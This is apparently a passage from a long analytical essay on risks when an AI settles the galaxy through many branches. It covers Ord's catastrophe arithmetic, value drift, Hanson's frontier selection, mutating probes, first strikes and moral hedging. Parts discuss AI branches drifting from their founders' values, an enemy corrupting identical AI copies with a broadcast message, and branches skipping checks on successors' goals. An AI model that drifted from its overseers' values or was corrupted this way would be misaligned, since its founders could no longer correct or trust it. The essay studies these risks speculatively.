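The risk is lowest at six settlements. Going from five to six cuts the chance that all fail separately from ten in a million to one in a million, and adds only one in a million to the chance of a disaster that spreads. A seventh settlement adds another one in a million but removes only 0.9 in a million. At about 105,000 settlements, civilization is in as much danger as it was on a single planet. At a million, the risk is 63%, calculated with the exact expression 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ because simply adding the risks would give 100%.

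Ord called the model overly simple and its parameters arbitrary, so six settlements is not a recommendation. But the general pattern doesn't depend on his numbers. If each settlement has any fixed chance of destroying all the others, backups help at first, but adding more eventually increases the risk. Making such disasters a thousand times rarer only moves the safest number from six to nine, because each backup divides the risk of all the settlements failing independently by ten. However, it would then take a billion settlements for the total risk to reach 63%.

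In a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems, each system's chance of destroying everything would have to be about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk near 1%. Ord thinks humanity might get its risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries without too much difficulty, but he is less sure that anyone could reach the lower figure. He points out that the actual chance has to be that low, but people can be much less confident that they have achieved it.

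A civilization that faced a constant 1% risk of destruction each century would eventually be destroyed. To have a chance of surviving indefinitely, Ord says, it has to cut its risk by some constant fraction every century. If the risk began at 1% and halved each century, the total over all time would be no more than 2%. Expansion makes this harder. If the number of branches doubled each century, each branch's chance of causing a disaster would have to fall by three-quarters each century for the total risk to halve.

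Distance protects branches less than one might expect. A bubble of vacuum decay that began on the far side of the galaxy would still arrive, though it could take up to 100,000 years. In the comments on Stone's post, Jelle Donders suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light might escape each other's disasters for good, but Dan Keys corrected him. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move at about 94% of the speed of light relative to each other, so light from one can still catch the other. Only the expansion of the universe separates branches permanently. The n in Ord's formula should therefore count the branches close enough for their disasters to reach one another, which includes every branch in the Milky Way.

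### What a difference in values adds

Ord's formula has no term for values. Even if preventing value drift kept a million branches perfectly faithful to their founders, and all of them wanted to avoid disaster, together they would still have a 63% chance of destroying civilization each century if each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing a fatal accident.

Ord doubts that adding people raises the risk of disaster as much as adding star systems does. Doubling the population of a well-governed system need not double its chance of causing a disaster, because the government can restrain its most careless citizens. But nobody nearby can restrain a careless branch, and the galaxy is only as safe as its most irresponsible or unlucky star system. The risk therefore depends on how many places decide for themselves how much care to take.

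Divergence adds the chance that some branches will stop taking care. Suppose there are a million branches, and each careful branch has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everything in a century. If all of them are careful, the total risk is 0.1%. Suppose instead that one branch in a thousand becomes so absorbed in some project that it neglects safety and takes a thousand times as much risk. Those thousand branches add another 0.1%, which doubles the total. A single branch that wanted a disaster and knew how to cause one could raise the risk to nearly 100%.

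Most changes in values wouldn't make a branch want vacuum decay. If the Tau Ceti branch had come to want ore for its own sake, it still wouldn't want vacuum decay, because the bubble would destroy the ore. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to preserve the universe. Self-replicating weapons are different because a branch might expect to be unharmed by them, and it could then gain from a disaster that ruined everyone else.

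A branch might also prefer an empty galaxy to the one it has. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting such a catastrophe is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. A change of values in one branch could give another branch this motive, even if the second branch's own values hadn't changed. For example, the Proxima branch might keep its original concern for creatures that can feel, and learn that another branch has filled its region with creatures in agony. If Proxima couldn't stop this in any other way, its original values might lead it to destroy both regions.

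### What changes if the branches are identical

The argument that disaster is inevitable assumes that star systems' risks are independent of one another. OscarD, another commenter on Stone's post, suggested breaking this assumption. Identical copies of an AI would come close to breaking it, since they make the same decision whenever they have the same information.

Suppose an AI's design has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that would lead it to run a fatal experiment. If a million branches had different designs, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one would run the experiment would be 63%. If the branches were identical and faced the same choice, either all or none would run it, so the chance of disaster would be one in a million however many branches there were.

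This helps only with mistakes in the decision. Suppose instead that the copies, because they share a design, all approve an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each time, and a million of them run it once each. The outcomes are still independent, so the chance of at least one disaster is again 63%. A copy that knew a million others were reaching the same decision might refuse a risk that an AI on its own would accept.

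The uncertainty may instead be about physics. If the laws of nature mean that an experiment either always causes a disaster or never does, the first branch to try it shows which, and further trials add no risk. MichaelStJules, also commenting on Stone's post, suspected that Stone was treating events as more independent than he should. He compared the problem to flipping a coin without knowing whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. If tails means disaster, each head makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed and therefore safe.

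For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that physics rules out a certain disaster and a 10% chance that it is possible, in which case each branch has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it per century. The chance that it ever happens can't exceed 10%, however many branches there are and however long they last. If a million branches get through one century safely, they should lower their probability that the disaster is possible from 10% to about 4%. After five safe centuries, it should be below 0.1%.

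Stone accepted the point but replied that a galactic civilization would need a coin that always lands heads. He didn't see how the civilization could tell that coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time.

Real branches would fall somewhere between identical and independent. If a million branches formed 1,000 groups whose members still decided alike, they would make about 1,000 separate decisions. The number of groups would grow as the branches learned different things, even if their final values never changed. Divergence in values would split the groups further.

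### The danger of sameness

Identical branches make poor backups if the disaster comes from something they share. The term 0.1ⁿ in Ord's model shrinks quickly only because the settlements fail independently. Suppose one-hundredth of each settlement's 10% risk comes from a shared flaw that would destroy them all in the same century. Six settlements would then have a total risk of about 0.1% per century, more than 140 times the figure in Ord's example, and adding more settlements could not bring it below 0.1%.

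Shared flaws can cause distant branches to fail together without any signal passing between them. If every copy had a clock that failed 10,000 years after launch, copies launched together would all break down at the same time. A flaw triggered only by an unusual event would be less dangerous, because the first copy to fail might warn the others. The Proxima branch, for example, would learn of a failure at Tau Ceti after about a decade and might have time to repair itself.

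An enemy could exploit sameness. If it captured one branch, it could study that branch's AI and test messages on copies of it until one corrupted them. It could then broadcast that message to every other branch. Self-replicating weapons would have to travel to each star and fight there, but the message would move at the speed of light and work wherever the AI was the same. Stone lists weakness through sameness as one way a galactic society might collapse. He imagines a civilization that has settled on a single ideal, such as simulated minds in a state of bliss, and filled the galaxy with it. One computer virus or hostile superintelligence might destroy all of it.

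Instead of different values, the founders could give the branches the same final goals but different hardware, software and methods of reasoning, so that a virus written for one would fail on another. They would lose some of the predictability that makes identical copies safer, and minds that reason differently may interpret the same goal differently. This approach also wouldn't help if the goals themselves were mistaken.

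OscarD recognized that star systems that all behaved alike might be safer but would leave less room for liberty and for different ways of living well. He thought that a secure galaxy might require some conformity.

### How many of the disasters are real

Finnveden replied to Stone that interstellar travel probably won't doom the long-term future. Settling other stars is slow and difficult, so he expects very capable AIs to exist first and, if people have aligned them, to have plenty of time to find solutions. If the danger were predictable, people could prepare for it, for instance by sending AI monitors with every expedition. He also thinks things might go well without any coordination, because many of the dangers on Stone's list are less serious than they look.

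Self-replicating machines could probably wipe out a young civilization without advanced technology. But an advanced civilization could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they became too powerful. Finnveden thinks space is more likely than not to be *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding a region takes far fewer resources than conquering or destroying it. If so, the entries for superintelligence and aliens are also much weaker, since both depend on attackers having the advantage.

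Vacuum decay worried him more, but he thought the 50% figure came from a misreading. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed 20 physicists. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable and an 18.8% chance that, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could make it decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide because the physicists disagreed widely. According to *Vacuum Decay*, a post about the same survey, their answers on metastability fell into three groups of similar size, at 0–10%, 50% and 70–95%.

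Stone answered that he was persuaded by one respondent, a physicist who was certain that technology could trigger decay in a metastable vacuum because sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave a counterexample. Physics can describe a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. I find this convincing against the general principle, but it doesn't show that technology couldn't trigger vacuum decay.

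*Destroying the universe* gives a 70% chance that the vacuum is metastable, but concludes that probably nobody could trigger its decay on purpose. Spontaneous decay is too rare to matter here. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports an estimate of one event every 10⁷⁹⁴ years in a cube about 3 billion light-years on each side. More branches wouldn't make it more frequent, and would add to the danger only if they could build something that nature never produces. *Vacuum Decay* notes that even the largest supernovae come nowhere near triggering decay.

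These corrections make a large difference. If all ten of Stone's guesses were independent, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one of the catastrophes is both possible and fatal. But the guesses about machines, superintelligence and aliens are likely to be right or wrong together, because all three depend on whether attackers have the advantage. If attackers don't have it, and loss of value can't spread, the chance falls to about 13%. This figure assumes a 9% chance that technology could trigger vacuum decay and a 1% chance for each item of speculative physics, which he says would be the conservative figure. It leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, which he expects to outnumber those on the list.

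Sharmake, another commenter, thought "unacknowledged tail risks" would describe the problem better than probable doom. A tail risk is an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. On this view, a civilization with large energy collectors around even one star would be nearly impossible to wipe out unless today's physics is badly wrong.

The entry for loss of value matters most to the dispute about divergence. Finnveden was quite concerned about something of this kind, but objected that it doesn't belong with the others. A bubble of vacuum decay destroys everything it reaches, wherever it starts, whereas a branch that stops caring about its inhabitants doesn't make any other branch stop caring. If one branch in a thousand went wrong and kept to its own region, civilization would lose about a thousandth of its value. It would lose more if the branch's new values led it to create something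 much worse than an empty region. The damage could also spread if the branch conquered its neighbors or persuaded others by radio, which would be easiest if the branches were identical.

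## Models of competition and war between branches with different values

A branch whose values have changed could gain influence without attacking or persuading anyone. Most stars would still be unsettled when the branches began to differ, and whoever settled a star first would decide what happened there. If branches with certain values settled stars faster than the rest, those values would govern a growing share of the galaxy, even if no branch's values ever changed again.

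### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. He assumed that the settlers' values differ or can change, that each colony acts on its own, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so the first to arrive keeps the star. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the wave has already passed through many generations.

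Each colony grows for a while and then launches *seeds*, craft that can each found another colony. Let R be the resources the colony can use for seeds when it launches, C the resources each seed requires, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The number of seeds that survive is G = R/(C × A).

If one seed in a hundred survives, a colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds will settle ten new stars. A colony that launches as soon as it can build 100 will settle only one, but it will do so earlier, and the new colony will launch earlier too. After enough generations, the impatient line is alone at the front, and the patient line keeps arriving at occupied stars. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, only one of a colony's seeds survives on average to found another colony. If more survived, some settlers could launch sooner and pull ahead.

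A slightly slower branch can lose this race. Suppose stars are 5 light-years apart, probes travel at 10% of the speed of light, and one branch needs 50 years at each star to build the next probe. It advances one star every 100 years. A second branch spends an extra ten years at each star building homes for its inhabitants, so it advances one star every 110 years and is a century behind by the tenth star. If both branches head in the same direction, the second loses nearly all the new stars, although it is only about 10% slower.

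Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers at the front use up whatever supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. They have no use for resources that yield benefits slowly, which might include most of a star's light.

So the values that win the race need not be the ones that govern most of the galaxy in the end. A slower group that wanted the leftover starlight could settle behind the front. Hanson thought that slower waves of settlers with different preferences were perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. In a mailing-list message from the same year, he found it plausible that mutation would produce squatters behind the pioneers, but he didn't know how much mutation to expect. If the front-runners moved on and left nobody to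 defend the stars they had stripped, the founders' values could survive in branches that were willing to settle behind them.

The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and might therefore favor different strategies. Suppose 1% of the branches at the frontier have values that help them expand, and the ratio of these branches to all the others grows by 1% with each hop. The table shows their share of the frontier after it has advanced 5,000 light-years.

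| Length of each hop | Number of hops | Final share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 50 light-years | 100 | 2.7% |
| 500 light-years | 10 | 1.1% |

An AI that wanted the frontier to keep its values could therefore send its probes a long way at a time. It could also tell all its copies to obey a speed limit, so that none had to give up everything else to keep pace. Hanson (2008) argued that the goals and habits that spread will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, coordination is only local, within a body or a tribe, and larger groups compete.

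A speed limit on expansion would be hard to enforce on a branch that stopped accepting it. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who get ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. As long as every copy kept the original values, the limit would hold and selection would have no differences to act on. But a single changed branch that broke the limit early could determine how fast everyone else expands.

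### Value drift as a random walk

Hanson has also argued that human values have drifted throughout history in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go. Each step in a random walk goes in a random direction, so the steps partly cancel out. After n equal steps, the typical distance from the start is about √n steps. If values moved one step per century, they would typically be about 10 steps from where they began after 10,000 years, and about 100 after a million. Two branches that drifted independently for a million years would typically be about 140 steps apart.

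Under a random walk, the distance between the branches' values and the founders' keeps growing, though ever more slowly. How much this matters to the founders depends on how quickly they stop caring about values as those values become less like their own. If they would be nearly as happy with a distant descendant's values as with their own, the drift matters little to them. If they value only views close to their own, they should expect to dislike almost everything their branches eventually do.

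Human history is weak evidence about AIs that can compare themselves with an exact record of their original values. Hanson accepts that designers may be able to protect an AI's values from change, but he expects the mix of values to drift anyway as influence passes from some agents to others. For example, one branch might find a star with unusually rich resources and send out twice as many probes as its neighbors. Its values would then become more common, even though no AI's values had changed.

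He also expects values to drift faster when society changes faster. If that applied to AIs that think 1,000 times faster than people, the values of two branches could drift far apart between messages.

### Probes that mutate

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilizations would choose not to build self-replicating probes, because copying errors would pass from each generation to the next with unintended effects. In the worst case, the probes might convert a species and its technology into more probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified enough to keep such a ban, since a few dissenters could build a probe. A single AI might keep the ban more easily, but doing so would leave it without branches.

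Axel Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, argues that if somebody built the probes anyway, errors would eventually stop them. He starts from an old problem in biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, also make the proteins for new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the process collapses. Above a critical level of accuracy, the error rate settles down, which is why living cells can keep reproducing.

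In Kowald's example, each probe works 95% as well as its parent. Copying takes longer as quality falls, and stops when a probe works only 10% as well as the original. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light-years.

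Kowald agrees that engineers could avoid this with more accurate machinery. He thinks they wouldn't bother, because accuracy takes time and beings who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI that cared about distant resources.

Competition would also eventually favor a slower probe design that does not deteriorate over a faster one that does. Kowald's probes take 500 years to make their first copy. By his formula, a rival that always took 600 years but never deteriorated would fall behind at first and take the lead at the eighth star. The errors in his model affect only machinery, however, and leave the software unchanged. A branch could therefore keep its founders' values perfectly and still lose the ability to build another probe.

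Forgan modeled probes that turn on one another. Some mutate into predators, which take other probes apart for materials because this may use less energy than starting from raw rock. If R is the number of prey at a star and P the number of predators, and we leave out travel between stars, his equations are:

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = fPR − gP

The rate at which prey copy themselves is b, K is the number of prey the star can support, and d is the rate at which predators destroy prey. Predators multiply at a rate f that depends on how many prey they meet, and break down at a rate g. Forgan ran the equations for 500 stars in the region of the Milky Way thought most suitable for life, with probes moving between neighboring stars.

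In Forgan's basic case, the two populations rose and fell about every 9 million years before settling down. Each star could support 20,000 prey, but setting both equations to zero gives a balance of about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. When he varied the growth rates, the population limits and the rate of travel, the timing changed, but large numbers of prey always survived. He concluded that predators couldn't explain why we see no alien probes. The same result would be a large loss for an AI that wanted its original probes to control the galaxy, because it would have only a twentieth of the probes it could have had.

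The prey survive because predators starve when prey become scarce. If a hostile branch could also mine asteroids, it could destroy the last faithful probe and still survive. Forgan also left out predators that eat one another, which would help the prey.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) adds two protections for the original probes. Engineers could design probes to recognize mutants as their own kind, so a mutant would become a predator only if a further mutation broke this recognition. The original probes could also hunt the predators. For branches of an AI, these protections might conflict. Branches that treated a changed branch as one of their own would have less reason to fight it, but would also let its values spread.

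The original probes also have a geometric advantage. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes probes that spread from home in every direction at top speed. A predator appears later, behind the front, and it too must stop to copy itself, so its region stays smaller than theirs. If it stopped less often, it might catch them in one direction, but not in all directions. This argument assumes unlimited space. In a galaxy, the original probes would eventually run out of new stars, and the predators could catch up. If separate mutations produced enough predators around home, they might also contain the original probes.

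In all these models, each kind of probe behaves in a fixed way. But a branch run by a superintelligence could study the same equations and change its strategy.

### Whether winning requires different values

Suppose the Proxima branch wants happy inhabitants, and a rival wants only to expand. If Proxima sees that the rival will take every empty star, it can copy the rival's methods, sending probes just as fast and building its habitats after the race is over. An agent with almost any final goal has the same option, so competition need not favor one goal over another. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued for separating deliberation about values from competition in roughly this way.

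Proxima might lose little by waiting. A race across the galaxy at 10% of the speed of light would take about a million years, and a star like the Sun has about 5 billion years left, so Proxima would lose only about 0.02% of that star's remaining light by waiting until the race ended. It would lose more if the race used up materials its inhabitants needed.

The main objection is that Proxima has to trust its successors. Each probe must race as hard as the rival's probes and still want to build habitats a million years later. The rival may accept any powerful successor, whatever its goals, so it can skip checking what its new probes want. If Proxima spends ten years at every star checking a new probe, it loses the race just as it would if it stopped to build homes.

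On this view, competition favors AIs that care little whether their successors share their values. But an AI that did not care at all would leave few successors like itself, so some intermediate level of care might spread most. Lines of AIs with that level of care would keep producing new values, and competition would keep selecting among them.

The pressure toward unfaithful successors depends on how much work it takes to check them. Comparing two digital copies bit by bit is quick, so a branch that launches unmodified copies gains almost nothing by skipping the check. Checking is harder when a branch needs a new kind of mind to use a new technology or survive somewhere unfamiliar, because nobody knows how that mind will behave. The pressure should therefore be strongest while technology is still improving. Hanson's model begins after technology has stopped improving, when a faithful branch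 could reuse a design it had already tested. His selection effect might therefore come too late to change the values of branches that had kept them through the earlier period.

Even a branch that perfectly preserves its original values has to decide when to stop competing. If its neighbors might attack as soon as it turned its resources to habitats, it would have to keep preparing for war, perhaps forever, without acting on those values.

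### Fear and first strikes

Stone draws on the philosopher Phil Torres, who argued in the 2018 article *Space colonization and suffering risks* that settling the galaxy would make civilization less safe. Torres expected colonies to become so different and so distrustful of one another that each would have a reason to strike first.

Two branches could go to war even if neither wanted to. Suppose the Proxima and Tau Ceti branches each rate peace at 100, a successful first strike at 80, and losing everything to a surprise attack at 0. If p is the probability that Tau Ceti will attack, waiting is worth 100(1 − p) to Proxima. If p is above 20%, that is less than 80, and Proxima would do better to strike. Tau Ceti can make the same calculation, and once it realizes that Proxima might strike for this reason, it will raise its own estimate of the danger.

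The drained ocean might make Proxima suspect that Tau Ceti's values have changed, even if Tau Ceti had only been mistaken about the animals. A reassuring message would be more than a decade old when it arrived, and the branch that sent it might have changed since. Faithful copies could avoid this problem because each could work out that the other would prefer peace.

*Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, makes a related case against expansion into space. As Stone recalls it, Deudney considered a self-sustaining colony on Mars the point of no return, because its culture would grow apart from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. Such a colony could answer a question from Earth within the hour, so if Deudney is right, quick communication is not enough to let Earth control a colony.

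Hanson's selection argument leads to the opposite conclusion from a 1983 passage by Sagan and Newman, which he quotes. They argued that violent civilizations would not last long after inventing weapons that could destroy them, so those that survived long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least likely to conquer it. Hanson gives this as an example of astronomers relying on intuition about societies. Even if Sagan and Newman were right about the civilization that launched the first probes, a branch whose values changed afterward wouldn't have gone through the same selection.

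In the discussion of Stone's post, Ord considered his own argument about accidents more robust, and easier to analyze, than arguments about wars in space. The example above shows why arguments about war are fragile. If Tau Ceti had hidden weapons that would survive a first strike and retaliate, a strike might be worth only 40 to Proxima, which would then wait unless p was above 60%. If good defences left Proxima with 90 instead of 0 after a surprise attack, waiting would be worth at least 90 however likely an attack was, so Proxima would never have a reason to strike. Torres's argument therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can win.

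### Attack and defence

Stone concedes that defenders have usually had the advantage in war, but he argues that attackers now have it. Countries took centuries to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. For war in space, he can't conceive of a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them.

He says he is very uncertain and that most people he has discussed this with disagree. He also thinks star systems might be easy to defend until civilizations can use the whole output of a star. His main example of an unstoppable weapon, vacuum decay, is useless for conquest.

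Finnveden's case for defence starts from the fact that an attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area to destroy something very far away, for instance with a narrow laser beam or a fast-moving rock. The defender can move its possessions unpredictably, so the attacker doesn't know where to aim.

The distances between stars make a laser attack easy to dodge. Suppose the Proxima branch fires a laser at a habitat near the Sun. It sees the habitat where it was 4.2 years ago, and the beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by only 10 centimeters per second at the start of those 8.4 years, it would end up about 26,500 kilometers, or roughly twice the width of the Earth, from where Proxima expected it, ignoring gravity. To be sure of hitting a habitat one kilometer wide, Proxima would have to spread the beam over nearly three billion times the target's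 area.

Planets can't dodge like this, and a guided weapon could correct its course. A one-kilogram object at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100 kilotons of TNT, so even a few hits could do great damage. But the defenders might see the weapon steering, and they would have a whole star system's resources to stop it. An invading force would have to slow down before landing, and would arrive with only what it could carry. Finnveden presents unpredictable movement as just one argument and isn't very confident in his conclusion.

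His argument seems stronger than Stone's for ordinary weapons fired from another star. It applies less to an attack that begins inside the defender's own system, such as a computer virus or a fleet of machines that has hidden there for centuries.

If defenders have the advantage in space, the first branch to reach a star can probably keep it. Hanson assumed this when he ignored the resources needed to defend a colony against later arrivals. Strong defences would reduce the danger of war and make the race for empty stars more important. If attackers had the advantage, a fast settler might lose its stars to a slower branch that had spent its time building weapons.

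Strong defences would also confine a bad branch to whatever it had settled, but they would prevent anyone from rescuing its inhabitants. Aviel Parrack, who commented on Stone's post, once took comfort in the idea that a civilization could survive in small, self-powered outposts hidden between the stars, but came to think that survival wasn't enough. If another branch were torturing its inhabitants without end, a fleet sent to stop it in a just war might be unable to do anything.

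Correcting a bad branch might work best when defenders have a moderate advantage. Suppose an attacker needs k units of resources for each unit the defender has. If k is 5, one bad branch can't conquer a neighbor of the same size, but six neighbors together can conquer it. If k is 1,000, conquering it would take more than a thousand branches, most of them too far away to help. If k is less than 1, the bad branch can conquer its neighbors one at a time and use what it takes from each against the next.

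Even with a k of 5, the six neighbors would have to agree on a plan by radio and bring their forces together after journeys of decades or more. They would also have to be right about which branch had gone wrong. If six branches still held a mistake their founders had made, and the seventh had discovered it, the same advantage would let the six conquer the seventh and restore the mistake. With a k of 1,000, the seventh would be safe, but so would a branch that tortured its inhabitants. The others could still try to change either branch's behavior through argument or through moral trade, by offering it something it wanted.

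## Decision theory: when a spread of values is a hedge

A bad branch can be rescued, by force or by trade, only if some other branch has turned out well. Those who see divergence as a safeguard expect it to make at least one good branch more likely. Suppose an AI founds ten branches, each with a 40% chance of ending up with bad values. The branches might all turn out the same way, because they all inherit the same mistake or all escape it, or each might turn out well or badly independently of the others.

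| | All ten share one fate | Ten independent fates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of good branches | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that all are bad | 40% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least one is bad | 40% | 99.4% |

If each of ten copies independently has a 40% chance of being bad, the chance that all ten are bad is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%.

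Independence is an excellent protection if one good branch is enough, perhaps because it could later resettle the rest of the galaxy. But it makes ruin almost certain if one bad branch can ruin everything, for instance by releasing a weapon that spreads from star to star. If the value of the whole is the sum of the branches' values, independence makes no difference on average, because the founders can expect six good branches either way.

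Copies of one AI would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the founders made a mistake that ruins every branch, and that otherwise each branch has a one-in-seven chance of going wrong independently. Each branch still has a 40% chance of being bad, and the chance that at least one is bad is 85%. But the chance that all of them are bad is now about 30%, and adding branches can't reduce it below 30%. Founders who gave every branch the same values and then let them drift could therefore get most of the danger of divergence and little of the protection.

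### Dividing a hundred regions

The founders could give the branches different values from the start to protect against a mistake in their own. This would be a *hedge*, an arrangement that gives up some value if one's best guess is right in order to gain some if it is wrong. Suppose the founders have a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6 in moral view A and 0.4 in moral view B, and have to divide 100 regions between the two views. A region is worth something only if it follows the right view.

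If value is linear (proportional to the number of regions that follow the right view), giving all 100 regions to A has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. An even split is worth 50, because half of the regions will be right whichever view is true. Moving a region from A to B lowers its expected value from 0.6 to 0.4, so the founders should not move any.

Now suppose value grows with the square root of the number of right regions. Giving everything to A is worth 0.6 × √100 = 6.0, and an even split is worth √50, or about 7.07. The split is better because returns diminish. The first 50 regions that follow the right view are worth 7.07, and the next 50 add only 2.93. If the founders move 50 regions to B, they lose 2.93 if A is right and gain 7.07 if B is right, which is worthwhile even though A is more likely. The best division is about 69 regions for A and 31 for B.

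The results change if regions that follow the wrong view do harm. Suppose value is linear and each wrong region cancels out one right region. Giving everything to A is then worth 60 − 40 = 20, and an even split is worth nothing, because 50 regions always cancel out the other 50.

Harm can also outweigh diminishing returns. If the value of good regions is the square root of their number, but each wrong region subtracts 0.2, giving everything to A is worth −2.0 and an even split is worth −2.9. The founders would do better to leave most regions empty. For example, settling 14 for A and 3 for B would be worth about 1.5.

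A split becomes more attractive if harm grows faster than the number of bad regions. For example, if 100 bad regions were four times as bad as 50, giving everything to A would risk a disaster that an even split avoids. So the founders need to know how quickly good and harm grow with the number of regions, as well as how likely each view is to be right.

### Whether moral value has diminishing returns

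Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the value of the future probably has no diminishing returns that matter in practice. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth half as much as the best one we could realistically achieve if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction. They use the term *mostly-great future* for any future worth more than half as much as the best one.

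On some moral views, twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good. We could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. If value is linear in this way, the founders should back their best guess.

Other views limit how much good there can be. The most natural version applies the limit to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that our contribution would then be tiny, so the value curve would be almost a straight line over the range we affect. Suppose a million regions elsewhere are already going well. On the square-root rule, 100 more good regions would add 0.0500 and 50 more 0.0250. Giving everything to A is now worth 0.030 and an even split 0.025, the same ratio as in the linear case.

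Returns can still diminish if the limit applies only to the difference that our own civilization makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. Someone who held one might turn down an option that gave the universe a better chance of reaching every level of goodness. Even if such a view is right, whether it favors a spread of values depends on how it combines good with bad.

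One method counts good and bad separately, with a limit on each. Suppose a hundred billion extremely happy people around one star would bring the total good halfway to its limit. If the method treats good and bad alike, one star system full of misery would bring the total bad halfway to its limit. A civilization that filled every reachable star would then lose about half its value because of a single terrible system. One bad branch can therefore do nearly as much damage as the weapon in the earlier example, although it never leaves its own region.

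The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Independent branches do much better under this method. If each of the ten branches has a 60% chance of being good, there is a 63% chance that the good ones outnumber the bad, a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance that the bad ones outnumber the good. If all ten must turn out the same way, the chance that the bad outnumber the good is 40%. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find this method strange too. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equal misery would together be worth nothing, and adding one happy star system could make the whole future mostly great.

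If the founders were unsure which of these views is right, they would need a way to compare what is at stake under each. The calculations for A and B assumed that a right region is worth the same whether A or B is true. If it were worth twice as much under B, giving everything to B would be worth 80, and giving everything to A would still be worth 60.

One way to make such comparisons is to assume that the gap between extinction and the best achievable future is equally large on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to respond by cutting the weight they gave to views with no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, so Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method. On the methods they find more plausible, the gap is larger for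 views with no limit. Founders who gave some credence to both limited and unlimited views might therefore have to act largely as if value were linear.

### Chosen diversity and drift

If the founders chose the wrong view, regions that followed it might have little value, even though most serious moral views have a lot in common. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that getting a single value wrong can make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't mind boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it has really done either.

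Moorhouse and MacAskill think a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still lose most of its potential value. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve freedom. They might also fill the galaxy with machines that do nothing but feel bliss, when achievement and friendship also matter, or devote everything to achievement and friendship when only bliss matters.

To show how much damage one flaw can do, they treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future that is better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and the best in a thousand scores about 0.48.

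Suppose 100 branches each drew their values at random in this way. About 1.5% of draws would be at least half as good as that best future, so the chance that at least one branch did that well would be nearly 80%. But the average branch would still score 0.03. If value is linear, the founders would gain a great deal by aiming all the branches at a good target and almost nothing by scattering them.

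Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects we couldn't understand, but he thinks this will happen only if something that values such a galaxy works to bring it about. If values change without any standard of improvement, he expects "moral noise", such as a universe covered in paperclips.

This is why a chosen portfolio of moral views differs from drift. The founders give regions to view B because they think it might be right, whereas a branch can drift into values that nobody thinks might be right. Suppose 50 of the 100 regions drift from A to values that have practically no chance of being right.

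| | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 follow A | 60 | 6.0 |
| 50 follow A and 50 follow B | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 follow A and 50 have drifted | 30 | 4.2 |

Drift could make the ten branches' outcomes independent, but it would probably also make each branch more likely to go bad. If it raised that chance from 40% to 90%, the expected number of good branches would fall from six to one, and the chance that all ten went bad would be 35%, only slightly below the 40% for identical branches. If it raised the chance to 95%, all ten would go bad 60% of the time, and the founders would have done better with identical branches even if they needed only one good branch.

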